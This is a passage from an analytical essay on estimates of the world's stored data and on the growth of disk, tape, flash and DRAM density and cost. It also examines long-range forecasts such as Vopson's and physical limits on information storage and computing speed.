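The storage total measures how much people could have stored, not how much they kept. It also counts copies. If a million people own the same film on DVD, the inventory counts it a million times, because the compression removes repetition within a file but not between files.

In *How Much Information* (2000), Lyman, Varian and colleagues at Berkeley had tried to count only original content. They estimated that the world produced two to three exabytes of new information in 1999, whereas Hilbert and López put storage capacity in 2000 at 54 exabytes. The gap is far wider for television. A later Berkeley study estimated that the world's stations made 31 million hours of original programs in 2002, or 69 petabytes (thousandths of an exabyte). Hilbert and López's total for television in 2000 is 16,000 times as large, because it counts a program once for every set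 that showed it.

Estimates of original content depend on what counts as original. For PC hard disks, the Berkeley group's upper estimate of original content was a hundred times its lower one. Hilbert and López avoided the problem by counting copies, which is reasonable for a study of capacity but makes their totals a poor measure of how much humanity knows.

Bits also don't measure meaning or usefulness. By Hilbert and López's conversion, one minute of television contains as much information as 8 to 19 million written words, because it would take about that many to describe every visible detail. An earlier Japanese census of information had counted a minute of television as 1,320 words. Rashid, in *World's Data Storage Capacity Reaches 295 Exabytes*, reports that the information on paper, including books, newspapers and office documents, more than doubled between 1986 and 2007, from 8.7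 to 19.4 petabytes, but its share of the total fell from 0.33 to 0.007 percent. Hilbert and López acknowledge that their unit can't measure the value of information, and argue that researchers need to know the quantity before they can study value per bit.

### Scrutiny

The study passed peer review at *Science*, and its documentation is unusually thorough. López and Hilbert (2012), in *Methodological and Statistical Background*, list more than 1,100 sources in about 300 pages and explain their assumptions so that others can repeat or improve the work. The methods paper also describes alternatives to their main choices, such as measuring spending on servers instead of the number of servers, or the hours people spend with a medium instead of the bits it delivers.

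The methods paper also gives the information communicated in 2007 as 1.15 zettabytes, but a later page shows that this is the figure for 2000. The 2007 figure is about 1.9 zettabytes. Hilbert repeated the error in *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* (2015). Hilbert wrote or co-wrote most of the detailed discussion of the inventory, so the inventory has had less independent checking than its open documentation would allow.

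### Other estimates of the world's data

Market-research firms publish the most widely quoted figures. IDC, whose reports the storage company EMC sponsored, estimated that the "digital universe" contained 281 exabytes in 2007. Hilbert's review shows that this figure is close to Hilbert and López's 295 exabytes only by coincidence. IDC counted data that people created or sent during the year, including emails and text messages that they may not have kept. It also counted uncompressed digits and covered about half as many technologies as Hilbert and López did.

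Outsiders can check little of IDC's work. Its 2008 report has one page of notes on methods and lists 52 sources, along with internal databases that the public can't see. EMC also had a commercial interest in large forecasts, though that doesn't make them wrong. IDC's 2012 forecast of 40 zettabytes for 2020 was lower than its own later estimate of 64 for that year.

| Source | Year | Amount | What it counts |
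|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 1999 | 2–3 exabytes | New, original information |
| IDC | 2007 | 281 exabytes | Digital data created or sent, uncompressed |
| Inventory | 2007 | 295 exabytes | Storage capacity, compressed |
| Bohn and Short | 2008 | 3.6 zettabytes | Information Americans consumed outside work |
| Inventory, 2014 update | 2014 | 4.6 zettabytes | Storage capacity, compressed |
| IDC | 2020 | 64 zettabytes | Digital data created or copied |
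| IDC | 2020 | 6.7 zettabytes | Storage capacity, uncompressed |

By these figures, Americans consumed almost twice as much information in 2008 as the whole world received from broadcasts in 2007. Roger Bohn and James Short counted consumption from every source, including computer games, and did not compress it to a common standard. A 2014 study cited in Live Science's *How Big Is the Internet, Really?* is harder to reconcile with Hilbert's figures. It put the internet's storage capacity at 10^24 bytes, about 200 times Hilbert's total for all the world's storage that year. The internet can't store more than the world does, so at least one of these figures must be badly wrong.

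### Since 2007

Nobody appears to have repeated the full inventory. Hilbert's website lists updates for storage in 2014 and for telecommunication in 2014 and 2017, but none for computing. The 58 percent growth rate therefore covers a period that ended almost two decades ago, before much of the slowdown in ordinary processors and before AI companies began buying graphics chips in large numbers.

The storage update is much weaker than the original. In *Information Quantity*, Hilbert (2017) estimated 4.6 zettabytes for 2014 from a "mix of estimates" that included comparisons with IDC's reports. His website describes the updates as extrapolations. He writes that he normalized the data to the best compression methods of 2014 rather than those of 2007. Better compression should have lowered the totals for earlier years, but they are unchanged.

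The update still provides a rough test of a forecast Hilbert made in 2011. He told Scientific American, in *Down in the Data Dumps*, that storage doubled about every three years and that he was "pretty confident" the trend would hold for a couple more years. Extending that trend from 295 exabytes in 2007 gives 1.5 zettabytes for 2014, a third of his later estimate.

Digital storage had been growing by 55 percent a year, but it made up less than half of the total until 2002, so slower-growing analog media held down the overall rate. By 2007 storage was 94 percent digital, and total growth should have risen close to the digital rate. At 55 percent a year, digital storage alone would have reached about 6 zettabytes in 2014.

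IDC put the world's storage capacity in 2020 at 6.7 zettabytes. Hilbert's figure for 2014 was already 4.6 zettabytes, which would mean growth of only 6 percent a year. That is hard to believe, so either Hilbert's figure is too high or IDC's is too low. Compression can't explain the mismatch, since optimally compressed information never takes up more space than the raw capacity that holds it.

Doubling every three years from 2007 gives 5.9 zettabytes for 2020, close to IDC's 6.7. If IDC is right, Hilbert's simple forecast succeeded partly by luck, because two changes offset each other. Analog media stopped lowering the average growth rate, but the growth rate of digital storage fell by about half, to 27 percent a year. A forecast that allowed for the end of analog storage but kept the old digital rate would have given about 85 zettabytes for 2020, nearly 13 times IDC's figure. Such errors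 grow much larger in projections that extend the growth of the world's data for centuries.

IDC also estimated that in 2021 people still stored less than 2 percent of the 64 zettabytes of data created or copied in 2020, or at most about 1.3 zettabytes. A forecast of data created is therefore a poor guide to how much information the world will need to store.

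## Data density and cost on disks, tape and memory chips

The world's storage capacity depends partly on how many bits manufacturers fit on each disk, tape and memory chip. Areal density, the number of bits per square inch, is the best-documented measure of information density, recorded since the first hard disk in 1956. It had risen about a billionfold by 2025, but its doubling time has ranged from one to eleven years, and the price of storage has not always tracked density.

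### How a disk stores a bit

A hard disk contains spinning platters with a thin magnetic coating made of tiny grains, each of which acts as a magnet that can point in either of two directions. A head floating just above the surface records a bit by magnetizing a patch of grains. The patch needs many grains because they lie at random across its edges, and the resulting noise would obscure the signal if there were only a few.

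Thompson and Best, in *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, explained in 2000 why engineers could not keep shrinking this design. Halving every dimension fits four times as many bits on the surface, but each grain then has an eighth of its old volume and holds an eighth of the magnetic energy. Below a certain size, ordinary heat flips the grains and the data disappear. This is the superparamagnetic limit. The standard formula for the average time before a grain flips is

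t = t₀ × e^(KV/kT)

Here K is the energy per unit of volume that keeps the grain magnetized in one direction, V is the grain's volume, kT is the thermal energy and t₀ is about a nanosecond. If KV is 60 times kT, a grain keeps its direction for 3.6 billion years on average. Halving each of the grain's dimensions cuts KV to 7.5 times kT, and the grain then keeps its direction for only about two microseconds.

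Engineers have moved the limit in several ways. Perpendicular recording, which reached the market in the mid-2000s, magnetizes the grains upright instead of flat, allowing taller grains and a stronger writing field. Shingled recording overlaps the tracks like roof tiles, so a drive can't change one track without rewriting its neighbors. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) uses a material with a higher K, in which smaller grains stay stable. The head can't magnetize this material cold, so a laser heats each spot while the head writes to it.

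Earlier experts had predicted maximum densities of 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, and by 2000 disks stored nearly a hundred times the highest of these. Thompson and Best expected conventional recording to reach 100 to 200 gigabits per square inch and thought perpendicular recording might multiply that by two to four, to between 200 and 800. They also expected fundamental problems within ten years, though not an end to progress. Their estimate was much better than the earlier ones. Disks reached 750 gigabits per square inch in 2011, and density then rose very slowly.

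### Five rates of growth

The growth rates below come from densities in *Kryder's Law* (Scientific American, 2005) and two sets of IBM slides: *NAND, HDD and Tape Storage Technology Trends* (Lauhoff and Decad, 2024) and *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026).

| Period | Disk density at start and end (per square inch) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1990 | 2 kilobits to 100 megabits | 37% | 2.2 years |
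| 1990–2005 | 100 megabits to 110 gigabits | 59% | 18 months |
| 2005–2010 | 110 to 635 gigabits | 42% | 2.0 years |
| 2010–2023 | 635 to 1,400 gigabits | 6% | 11 years |
| 2023–2025 | 1,400 to about 2,130 gigabits | 23% | 3.3 years |

Disk density grew fastest around 2000. Grochowski and Halem (2003), in *Technological impact of magnetic hard disk drives on storage systems*, put the growth at 100 percent a year and expected it to slow. Their chart shows 25 percent a year before 1991, but growth from 1956 to 1991 must have averaged more than that. At 25 percent a year, the 1956 density of 2,000 bits per square inch would have reached about 5 million by 1991, a twentieth of the actual density.

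Price fell closely in line with the rise in density in those years. Grochowski and Halem found that the price of a given capacity fell by about 37 percent a year while density grew by 60 percent a year, and by half each year once density was doubling annually.

Researchers disagree about why disk prices fell more slowly after 2010. In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed about 40 percent of the world's capacity to make disk drives, and prices quickly doubled. Rieber and Muehlhauser, in their 2014 review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributed the slowdown to the floods. The engineer David Rosenthal disagreed, citing on his DSHR blog (2017) price data from Preeti Gupta of UC Santa Cruz in which the slowdown began in 2010, before the floods. By 2014, storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied.

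The density record supports Rosenthal, because a flood can raise prices for a year or two but can't explain why density only doubled in the next 13 years. The technology had already fallen behind schedule. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2012) reports that industry roadmaps had once expected HAMR to take over by early 2010. Seagate, one of the two largest disk makers, began shipping it in quantity only in early 2025. Competition had also weakened. After a series of mergers, Seagate and Western Digital held more than 85 percent of the market. Seagate's profit margin rose from 3 percent before the floods to 37 percent afterward, and Western Digital's rose from 6 to 16 percent.

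### Kryder's law and the projection for 2020

Scientific American's article named the trend after Mark Kryder, then Seagate's chief technology officer. It called the 18-month doubling of processor speed "a snail's pace" compared with disks, but its own disk figures, 100 megabits in 1990 and 110 gigabits in 2005, also give a doubling time of 18 months.

Kryder's law, like Moore's law, soon had several versions. Rosenthal and colleagues stated it as a doubling about every two years. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* put it at a thousandfold increase every 10.5 years, or a doubling every 13 months, but noted that disk density was growing only 30 to 40 percent a year. Disks kept up the faster pace for a few years around 2000, but not for a decade.

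In 2009, Kryder and his student Chang Soo Kim published a projection in the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Transactions on Magnetics*. To judge whether any of 13 new kinds of memory could replace disks by 2020, they projected what disks would be like that year, assuming that density would keep growing by about 40 percent a year. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) reported that, on that assumption, a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold more than 14 terabytes (TB) in 2020 and cost about $40. A typical 500-gigabyte drive cost about $100 in 2009.

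Many later accounts give the projected capacity as 40 TB, including Rosenthal and colleagues and, in effect, The Register (2014), which used 20 TB per disk. However, 14 TB fits the calculations better. If a 500-gigabyte drive's capacity grows by 40 percent a year, it reaches 14.5 TB after ten years. Rosenthal and colleagues also give the projected density as 10 terabits per square inch. In 2014 the best 2.5-inch disks held 667 gigabytes at roughly 0.9 terabits per square inch, so two disks at the projected density would hold about 15 TB.

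| | Projected for 2020 | Actual in 2020 | Actual in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, gigabits per square inch | 10,000 | 1,300 | About 2,130 |
| Two-disk, 2.5-inch drive | 14 TB | 2 TB | 2 TB |
| Price per terabyte | $2.90 | $19 | $15 |

The actual densities are IBM's figures for the best product shipped, so they form a series of records. The actual prices are averages. IBM divided the industry's revenue by the capacity it sold. A buyer with only $40 got less storage per dollar than average, because fixed costs dominate the price of a small drive. In December 2020, $40 bought between 250 GB and 1 TB, according to *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping*.

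The projection was therefore about seven times too high for capacity and density, and the actual price per terabyte was more than six times the projected price. Density would have had to grow by 31 percent a year from IBM's 2009 figure to reach the target, but it grew by 8.5 percent. In 2012, Rosenthal and colleagues had recalculated the target with growth of 20 percent a year, in line with the industry's reduced roadmap. Their result of 1,800 gigabits per square inch was also too high.

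Even larger drives hold less per disk than Kryder and Kim expected. *Seagate's 44TB Drive Is a Real Leap* (2026) describes the drives that Seagate began shipping to cloud companies in early 2026, which hold 44 TB on ten 3.5-inch disks. Each disk holds 4.4 TB, while Kryder and Kim expected 7 TB on a 2.5-inch disk, which has about half the surface.

Their main conclusion was more accurate than the projection behind it. They expected disks to still be cheaper per terabyte than every alternative in 2020, and disks were, at about a seventh of the price of flash memory. They assumed the 40 percent to make that comparison, although people often quote the resulting projection as a forecast.

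### When cost and density separate

Between 2010 and 2020 disk density only doubled, but the average price of a terabyte fell more than fivefold, from $100 to $19. Manufacturers put more platters into each drive, and buyers switched from small PC drives to large ones for data centers. In Lauhoff and Decad's figures, the industry sold less than half as many drives in 2020 as in 2010, but the average drive held almost nine times as much. Both changes have limits, because a drive has room for only so many platters and the switch ends once buyers stop buying small drives.

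Tape is an even clearer example of low density without high cost. In 2025 the standard LTO tape stored about 20 gigabits per square inch, a hundredth as much as a disk. But a cartridge holds about a kilometer of tape, and plastic film is cheap. Lauhoff and Shahidi put the price at about $2 per terabyte, assuming that data compress to 40 percent of their size. Without compression the price is about $5 per terabyte, still a third that of disk.

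Tape also has more room to improve, because its bits are larger. IBM's *Future of Tape* (2013) compares a bit on the LTO tape of the time, 4,750 by 65 nanometers, with one on a disk, 47 by 13. Tape density grew by 19 percent a year between 2012 and 2025, more than twice as fast as disk density. But tape has slowed too. Its density rose from 8.5 gigabits per square inch in 2017 to 20 in 2025, which is only 11 percent a year. The National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation on Archival Data Storage Technologies for the Intelligence Community* (2024) warned that the slowdown in disks will eventually reach tape, which follows the same path some years later. The IBM researchers work in the company's tape business, which is a reason for some caution about their optimism, though their density figures are easy to check against product specifications.

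### Flash memory and stacking

Flash memory, which engineers also call NAND, stores bits as electric charge in cells on a chip. Kryder and Kim expected it to stop improving before 2020 because its cells could not shrink much further. Manufacturers got around the problem by stacking cells in layers and storing several bits in each one. The density of a chip is then

bits per unit of area = layers × bits per cell / area of one column of cells

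Density can therefore rise while the cells get bigger. IBM's slides give a flat flash chip of about 2015 a density of 2,150 gigabits per square inch, or one bit per 300 square nanometers. A cell storing three bits took up 900 square nanometers, a square 30 nanometers across. The densest chips of 2025 stored about 18,600 gigabits per square inch, or one bit per 35 square nanometers. A plausible design for such a chip has 300 layers and three bits per cell. Each column of cells would then take up about 31,000 square nanometers, a square more than 170 nanometers across. Density rose almost ninefold, even though each cell in this design has about 35 times the area.

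Stacking flash memory cells in layers cuts the cost per bit less than shrinking them does. Smaller cells put more bits on the same wafer for roughly the same work, but each added layer needs more material and processing. From 2012 to 2025, flash density rose 34-fold, while the price of a terabyte fell only 11-fold, from $780 to about $70.

Over short periods, the price per terabyte can rise even as density increases. Lauhoff and Decad put flash at 9,806 gigabits per square inch and $50 per terabyte in 2023. For 2024, Lauhoff (2025) gives about 18,000 gigabits per square inch and $75 per terabyte. Density nearly doubled in a year while the price rose by half. The industry's revenue fell by more than a third in 2023 even though it sold more capacity, so the $50 price was probably unusually low because of a glut.

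### DRAM and Blok's price records

DRAM is the main working memory of a computer. Each bit needs a capacitor large enough to hold a readable charge, which makes the cells hard to shrink. Manufacturers have not yet managed to stack the cells in layers as they do with flash. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips is a stack of finished DRAM chips, which saves space, but each chip still has to be made separately.

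Rieber and Muehlhauser wrote their review partly in response to Kurzweil's claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially. They quoted figures on DRAM chip capacity from a standard textbook by Hennessy and Patterson. Capacity quadrupled every three years for 20 years, which is a doubling every 18 months. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Growth in DRAM capacity per dollar slowed as well. The price of SRAM, the faster memory inside processors, had been falling more slowly since 1990.

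Newer figures come from Rik Blok, who recorded prices in local computer shops in Canada from the 1990s to January 2021. In *Trends in Computing* (2011), which he kept updating, he reports that memory per dollar was doubling every 53 months (±19), while disk capacity per dollar was shrinking at a rate that would halve it in 85 months (±34).

Blok's figures reflect the recent trend because he gave older data progressively less weight, with a "memory" of 18 months, so one bad year can change the result. His disk figure also conflicts with IBM's, in which the average price per terabyte fell by a third between 2018 and 2020. Blok followed parts for home computers costing less than 2,000 Canadian dollars, while the IBM average increasingly reflected large drives for data centers. Home buyers could therefore see no improvement while cloud companies still got cheaper storage.

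### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Storage and memory then became more expensive for almost everyone, because AI companies' data centers needed more than manufacturers could supply. Retail prices of common PC memory kits roughly tripled in the last months of 2025. By June 2026, disk contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row, by increasing amounts, according to TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Manufacturers were serving data centers first, which left ordinary drives scarce.

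Brosdahl (2026), in *External Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled in Under a Year*, wrote in September that DRAM and flash prices had also "skyrocketed". A week later Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reported that disks and solid-state drives, which use flash, had doubled in price. If the industry's average disk price also doubled from its 2025 level, it returned to roughly its 2018 level.

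Disk density was meanwhile growing faster than it had for over a decade. Seagate's largest drives went from 32 TB in late 2024 to 44 TB in early 2026, yet *Seagate HAMRing customers* (Mellor, 2026) reported that the company's revenue per terabyte kept rising. *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Seagate had already sold most of its drives through 2028. The price increases are evidence of a shortage, not of a physical limit, and may reverse when supply catches up. But a forecast of storage costs has to allow for such shortages, which can't be predicted from a density curve.

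### DNA as a replacement

Kurzweil expects new technologies to keep replacing old ones, and DNA is the usual candidate for storage. A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, so each unit can encode up to two bits. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored about two megabytes in DNA at a density equivalent to 215 million gigabytes per gram, far denser than any disk or tape.

Writing those two megabytes cost about $7,000, or more than $3 billion per terabyte, which is 200 million times the price of disk in 2025. The DSHR blog (2024) cites a less favorable IBM comparison, in which writing to DNA costs about ten billion times as much as writing to disk and reading it once costs about a thousand times as much. Even if the cost of writing to DNA halved every year and disks never got cheaper, DNA would need 28 years to match disk by the first estimate and 33 by IBM's.

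Writing data to DNA is also slow. Machines build each strand one unit at a time, and each step takes seconds or minutes, so fast writing requires building enormous numbers of strands at once. In 2019 researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington demonstrated a fully automatic system that took 21 hours to write and read back the word "hello". An ordinary tape drive writes hundreds of megabytes per second, though the researchers were testing automation rather than speed.

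DNA could still become useful for rarely read archives, where its density and long life matter most. But it is not yet a reason to extend the disk trend, because its density was never the obstacle. Previous candidates also have a poor record. Kryder and Kim favored two of the 13 new technologies, phase-change memory and a type of magnetic memory chip. Intel sold Optane, which is widely thought to be phase-change memory, but abandoned it in 2022.

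### What would count as a return to the trend

For disks, a return to Kryder's law would mean that the density of products on sale grows by about 40 percent a year for at least five years. A shorter burst could be due to the switch to HAMR alone. For cost to keep pace, the price of a terabyte would also have to fall by about 29 percent a year. Density grew by 29 percent in 2024 and 18 percent in 2025, which is faster than before but still short of 40 percent.

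Manufacturers' projections for hard drive capacity differ. Western Digital expects to go from 40 TB drives in late 2026 to 100 TB by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Western Digital unveils massive 40TB HDD with energy-assisted recording tech* (2026). That is growth of 36 percent a year, close to the old rate if the number of platters stays the same. Seagate engineers El Batal and Prohofsky projected 50 TB drives for 2028 in *AI Driven Mass Storage Evolution* (2025), which is growth of only 7 percent a year from the 44 TB of early 2026.

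Industry roadmaps for storage have usually been too optimistic. Lauhoff and Decad compared roadmaps with the growth achieved in products since 2012. The roadmaps projected annual growth of 15 percent for disks, 34 percent for tape and 43 percent for flash, but the actual rates had been 4, 21 and 33 percent.

Kryder and Kim projected that disks would reach 10 terabits per square inch in 2020. Even if density grows at its old rate of 40 percent a year from 2025, disks will not reach that figure until 2030. At the 8.5 percent a year that density averaged between 2012 and 2025, they will reach it in 2044.

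## Projections carried to the physical limits of information density

Kryder and Kim extended their disk trend by eleven years and overshot by a factor of seven. Other projections extend growth for centuries, until it reaches physical limits. Melvin Vopson, a physicist at the University of Portsmouth, calculated when humanity will have produced as many bits as Earth has atoms. John Smart, a futurist at the Acceleration Studies Foundation, expects intelligent beings to keep shrinking their computers until the machines resemble black holes.

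### As many bits as atoms

Vopson (2020), in *The information catastrophe*, started from an IBM estimate that the world produces 2.5 × 10^18 bytes of data a day. This is 7.3 × 10^21 bits a year, which the abstract gives as roughly 10^21. If production grows by a fraction f each year, the total produced after n years is

N = (N₀/f) × ((1 + f)^(n+1) − 1)

where N₀ is the first year's production. Earth has about 10^50 atoms. Setting N to 10^50, dropping the −1, which is negligible here, and taking logarithms gives

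n = (log₁₀(10^50/N₀) + log₁₀ f) / log₁₀(1 + f) − 1

At 20 percent growth, the numerator is 28.14 − 0.70 = 27.44. Dividing this by log₁₀ 1.2 (0.0792) and subtracting 1 gives about 345 years.

| Growth per year | Years until bits equal atoms | Vopson's rounded figure | Shift if the starting figure is wrong tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,265 | 1,200 | 47 years |
| 20% | 345 | 340 | 13 years |
| 50% | 157 | 150 | 6 years |

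The last column is 1/log₁₀(1 + f), the time that production takes to grow tenfold. The starting figure, which comes from a 2012 book, is far too low. IDC's estimate for 2020, 64 zettabytes, is about 70 times as high, and using it makes the date for 20 percent growth 23 years earlier. The formula also counts every bit ever produced, although people keep less than 2 percent of new data for even a year. Counting only 2 percent makes the date 21 years later, so the two corrections almost cancel.

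The growth rate affects the projection far more than the starting figure does. If IDC's figures are right, digital storage grew by about 27 percent a year between 2007 and 2020. Using 27 percent instead of 20 shortens the projection from 345 years to 265. The starting figure would have to be wrong by a factor of 2.5 million to have the same effect.

Nobody can know the growth rate that far ahead. Hilbert and López's record of the world's data covers 21 years. When a record of that length is extended by 340 years, uncertainty about the average rate accounts for 94 percent of the variance of the forecast error, by Farmer and Lafond's formula. Vopson offered his rates as examples and conceded that growth could level off if the population or access to technology stops growing. But he also told Live Science, in *Half the atoms in the planet could be digital data by 2245*, that the rates were somewhat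 conservative, because IDC estimated growth at 61 percent a year.

Data growth would meet obstacles long before the bits outnumbered the atoms. Vopson took a bit on a modern disk to be 25 nanometers across, which gives an area of 625 square nanometers, though the paper prints 25. At that density and 20 percent annual growth, storing everything produced would take a recording surface as large as the whole Earth, oceans included, in about 90 years. Density will probably improve in that time, but the forecast for the following 250 years assumes that people will keep finding room to store the data and reasons to produce it.

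### The power forecast and a thousandfold error

Vopson also calculated when producing data would take as much power as humanity uses today. He assumed that future devices will write each bit with the least energy physics allows, which he took to be the Landauer limit, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. At that efficiency, writing all the data produced in his starting year would take 21 joules, roughly enough to lift two kilograms by one meter. This is an average of less than a millionth of a watt over the year.

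Humanity uses about 18.5 terawatts, or 18.5 × 10^12 watts. The journal article's abstract gives the figure as 18.5 × 10^15 watts, and its text equates that number with 18.5 terawatts. Vopson also used the wrong number to calculate the dates. Vopson (2020) used the right one in a version of *The Information Catastrophe* that he posted online in September, a month after the journal published the article.

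| Growth per year | Years in the journal article | Years in the September version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,060 | 918 |
| 20% | 285 | 246 |
| 50% | 130 | 110 |

The two abstracts round the 20 percent figures to 300 and 250 years. It is unclear whether the journal printed a formal correction. AIP Publishing's press release, *Digital Content on Track to Equal Half Earth’s Mass by 2245* (2020), gives the mistaken figure of 130 years and was still on the publisher's website in August 2026.

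Both versions contain another error. Vopson assigned a mass to each bit and wrote that at 50 percent annual growth the world's data would weigh one kilogram after about 50 years, in 2070. His own formula gives 86 years, and after 50 years the data would weigh less than half a milligram.

The journal *AIP Advances* accepted the article twelve days after receiving it and selected it as a featured paper. Anyone who knows that a terawatt is 10^12 watts can spot the first error, and a short calculation reveals the second. The reviewers evidently did not redo the calculations. One article can't show how common this is, but it is a good reason not to assume that someone has checked the arithmetic in a peer-reviewed paper. Errors in long exponential forecasts are also easy to miss, because even a large error can leave the result plausible. Here, a mistake of a factor of a thousand moved the 20 percent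 date by only 38 years, and 285 years looks no less plausible than 246.

Vopson also assumed that creating a bit must take as much energy as erasing one, which is a more serious problem for the power forecast than the wattage. The Landauer limit applies to erasure. In principle, a computer can copy a bit onto a blank medium without erasing anything, so the limit doesn't set a minimum energy for producing data. Real devices, though, use far more energy than the limit. If they always need a million times as much, the forecast date for 20 percent annual growth comes after 170 years instead of 246.

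### Whether information has mass

The most widely reported forecast was that digital information will make up half of Earth's mass by 2245. It requires the disputed assumption that a stored bit has a mass of its own, which the forecasts of bits and power do not need. Vopson had proposed this in 2019 as the "mass–energy–information equivalence principle". The mass he assigned to a bit is the Landauer energy divided by the square of the speed of light:

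m = kT ln 2 / c²

By this formula, one bit has a mass of 3.19 × 10^−38 kilograms at room temperature, about one 30-millionth the mass of an electron. All the data produced in 2020 would weigh about as much as one bacterium. Information would make up half of Earth's mass after 225 years if data production grew 50 percent a year, and after 495 years if it grew 20 percent a year.

The physicist Luis Herrera had published the same formula earlier. Herrera (2020), in *Landauer Principle and General Relativity*, argues that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of energy, so the bit has that energy and, by Einstein's E = mc², a corresponding mass. The inference that the bit has this energy is weak, because the heat released comes from the work someone does to erase the bit, so the bit need not have contained any of that energy beforehand.

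Lairez (2024) develops this objection in *On the Supposed Mass of Entropy and That of Information* by comparing a spring with a gas. Compressing a spring stores energy in it, which makes it very slightly heavier. Compressing a gas at constant temperature also takes work, but the gas releases all of that energy to its surroundings as heat. Its entropy falls while its internal energy and mass stay the same. Lairez argues that a set of independent bits behaves like the gas.

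Two thought experiments illustrate the difficulty. In the first, someone copies a hard drive, takes the copy to the other side of the world and erases the original. The erasure destroys no information because the copy still exists, but it would have destroyed information if there were no copy. The drive's mass can't depend on whether a distant copy exists. In the second, someone sets a bit to 0 twice. According to the equivalence principle, the bit should lose mass only the first time. But if the bit was already 0 at the start, neither operation changes the device.

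Lairez also rejects the Landauer limit as a general law, a much more controversial position. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*, a 2024 review, lists several recent papers defending the limit and calls the discussion "far from exhausted". The case against the mass of information doesn't depend on that dispute, since the comparison with the gas holds whether or not the limit is a general law.

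To test the principle, Vopson proposed weighing a one-terabyte drive when full and again after erasing it. He predicted a difference of 2.5 × 10^−25 kilograms, roughly the mass of one heavy atom, which would be extremely difficult to measure. Vopson acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had verified the principle. Herrera told Live Science that the idea still needed experimental proof and that there were "a lot more important problems than this one".

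Even if the principle were true, the mass forecast would conflict with the power forecast. By Vopson's formula, producing data in year 495 at 20 percent growth would take more power than two million Suns emit. His only mention of this obstacle is the phrase "assuming the planetary power limitations are solved".

### The Bekenstein bound on storage

Physicists have calculated how much information matter could hold at most. The best-known limit is the Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. It limits the entropy S of any system that fits in a sphere of radius R and has total energy E, including the energy of its mass:

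S ≤ 2πkRE / (ħc)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. Dividing by k ln 2 converts entropy to bits. For a mass of m kilograms and a radius of R meters, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10^43 × m × R bits. A kilogram in a one-liter sphere, which has a radius of 6.2 centimeters, could hold up to 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

Bekenstein (2001), in *Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics*, explains the argument for the bound using an object that is slowly lowered toward a black hole and then dropped in. The object's entropy disappears from the outside world, but the black hole's surface area grows, and its entropy increases in proportion. This increase must at least offset the loss to keep total entropy from falling. If the object had more entropy than the bound allows, the increase would be too small.

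Physicists have proposed many counterexamples to the Bekenstein bound. According to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), whether they succeed depends on how one defines energy and entropy. Some count the energy of fields inside a box but not the energy of the walls that confine them. Bekenstein generally insisted on counting the energy of the complete system, including the walls, and *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (Bekenstein, 2004) explains why several counterexamples fail under that definition.

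The looseness of the bound is a bigger problem for forecasting. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10^25 atoms, so 10^42 bits would mean about 10^17 bits per atom. In *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, Bekenstein (2014) wrote that the bound was too weak to be practically useful for limiting a planned computer memory.

### The Margolus–Levitin limit on speed

Another limit applies to speed. In quantum mechanics, a system can only be said with certainty to have changed from one state to another if the two states are "orthogonal", which means that a measurement can always tell them apart. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the time t this change takes is at least

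t ≥ h / (4E)

where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a mixture of energy levels Eₙ with probabilities pₙ, and each level oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and at time t is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

The two states are orthogonal when S(t) is zero. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every term and adding up gives

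Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

where Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts. If S is zero, both parts are zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1. Earlier limits had used the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. The spread can be as large as one likes while the average stays fixed, so those limits did not rule out an arbitrarily fast computer with a small average energy.

A system with one joule of energy can switch between two states at most 6 × 10^33 times a second. For a long sequence of different states, the maximum is half that, 3 × 10^33. Ordinary computers are far below these limits because each logic operation moves millions of electrons, according to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025).

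Some physicists doubt that the theorem limits computers. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, constructed theoretical systems whose computing speed can grow without limit relative to their energy. Jordan concluded that a speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely a computer can store information and how fast signals can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts this point.

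### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) combined limits on speed and memory in a thought experiment about the "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter.

1. All the mass counts as energy available for computing, so E = mc² = 9.0 × 10^16 joules.
2. The Margolus–Levitin limit then allows 4E/h = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more circuits makes each one slower, so the total stays the same.
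3. The memory is the largest entropy that this energy can have in one liter. Lloyd estimated it by treating the computer as pure radiation, which would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin and hold 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

Lloyd compares such a machine to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors and have to get rid of them as heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, it would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun produces.

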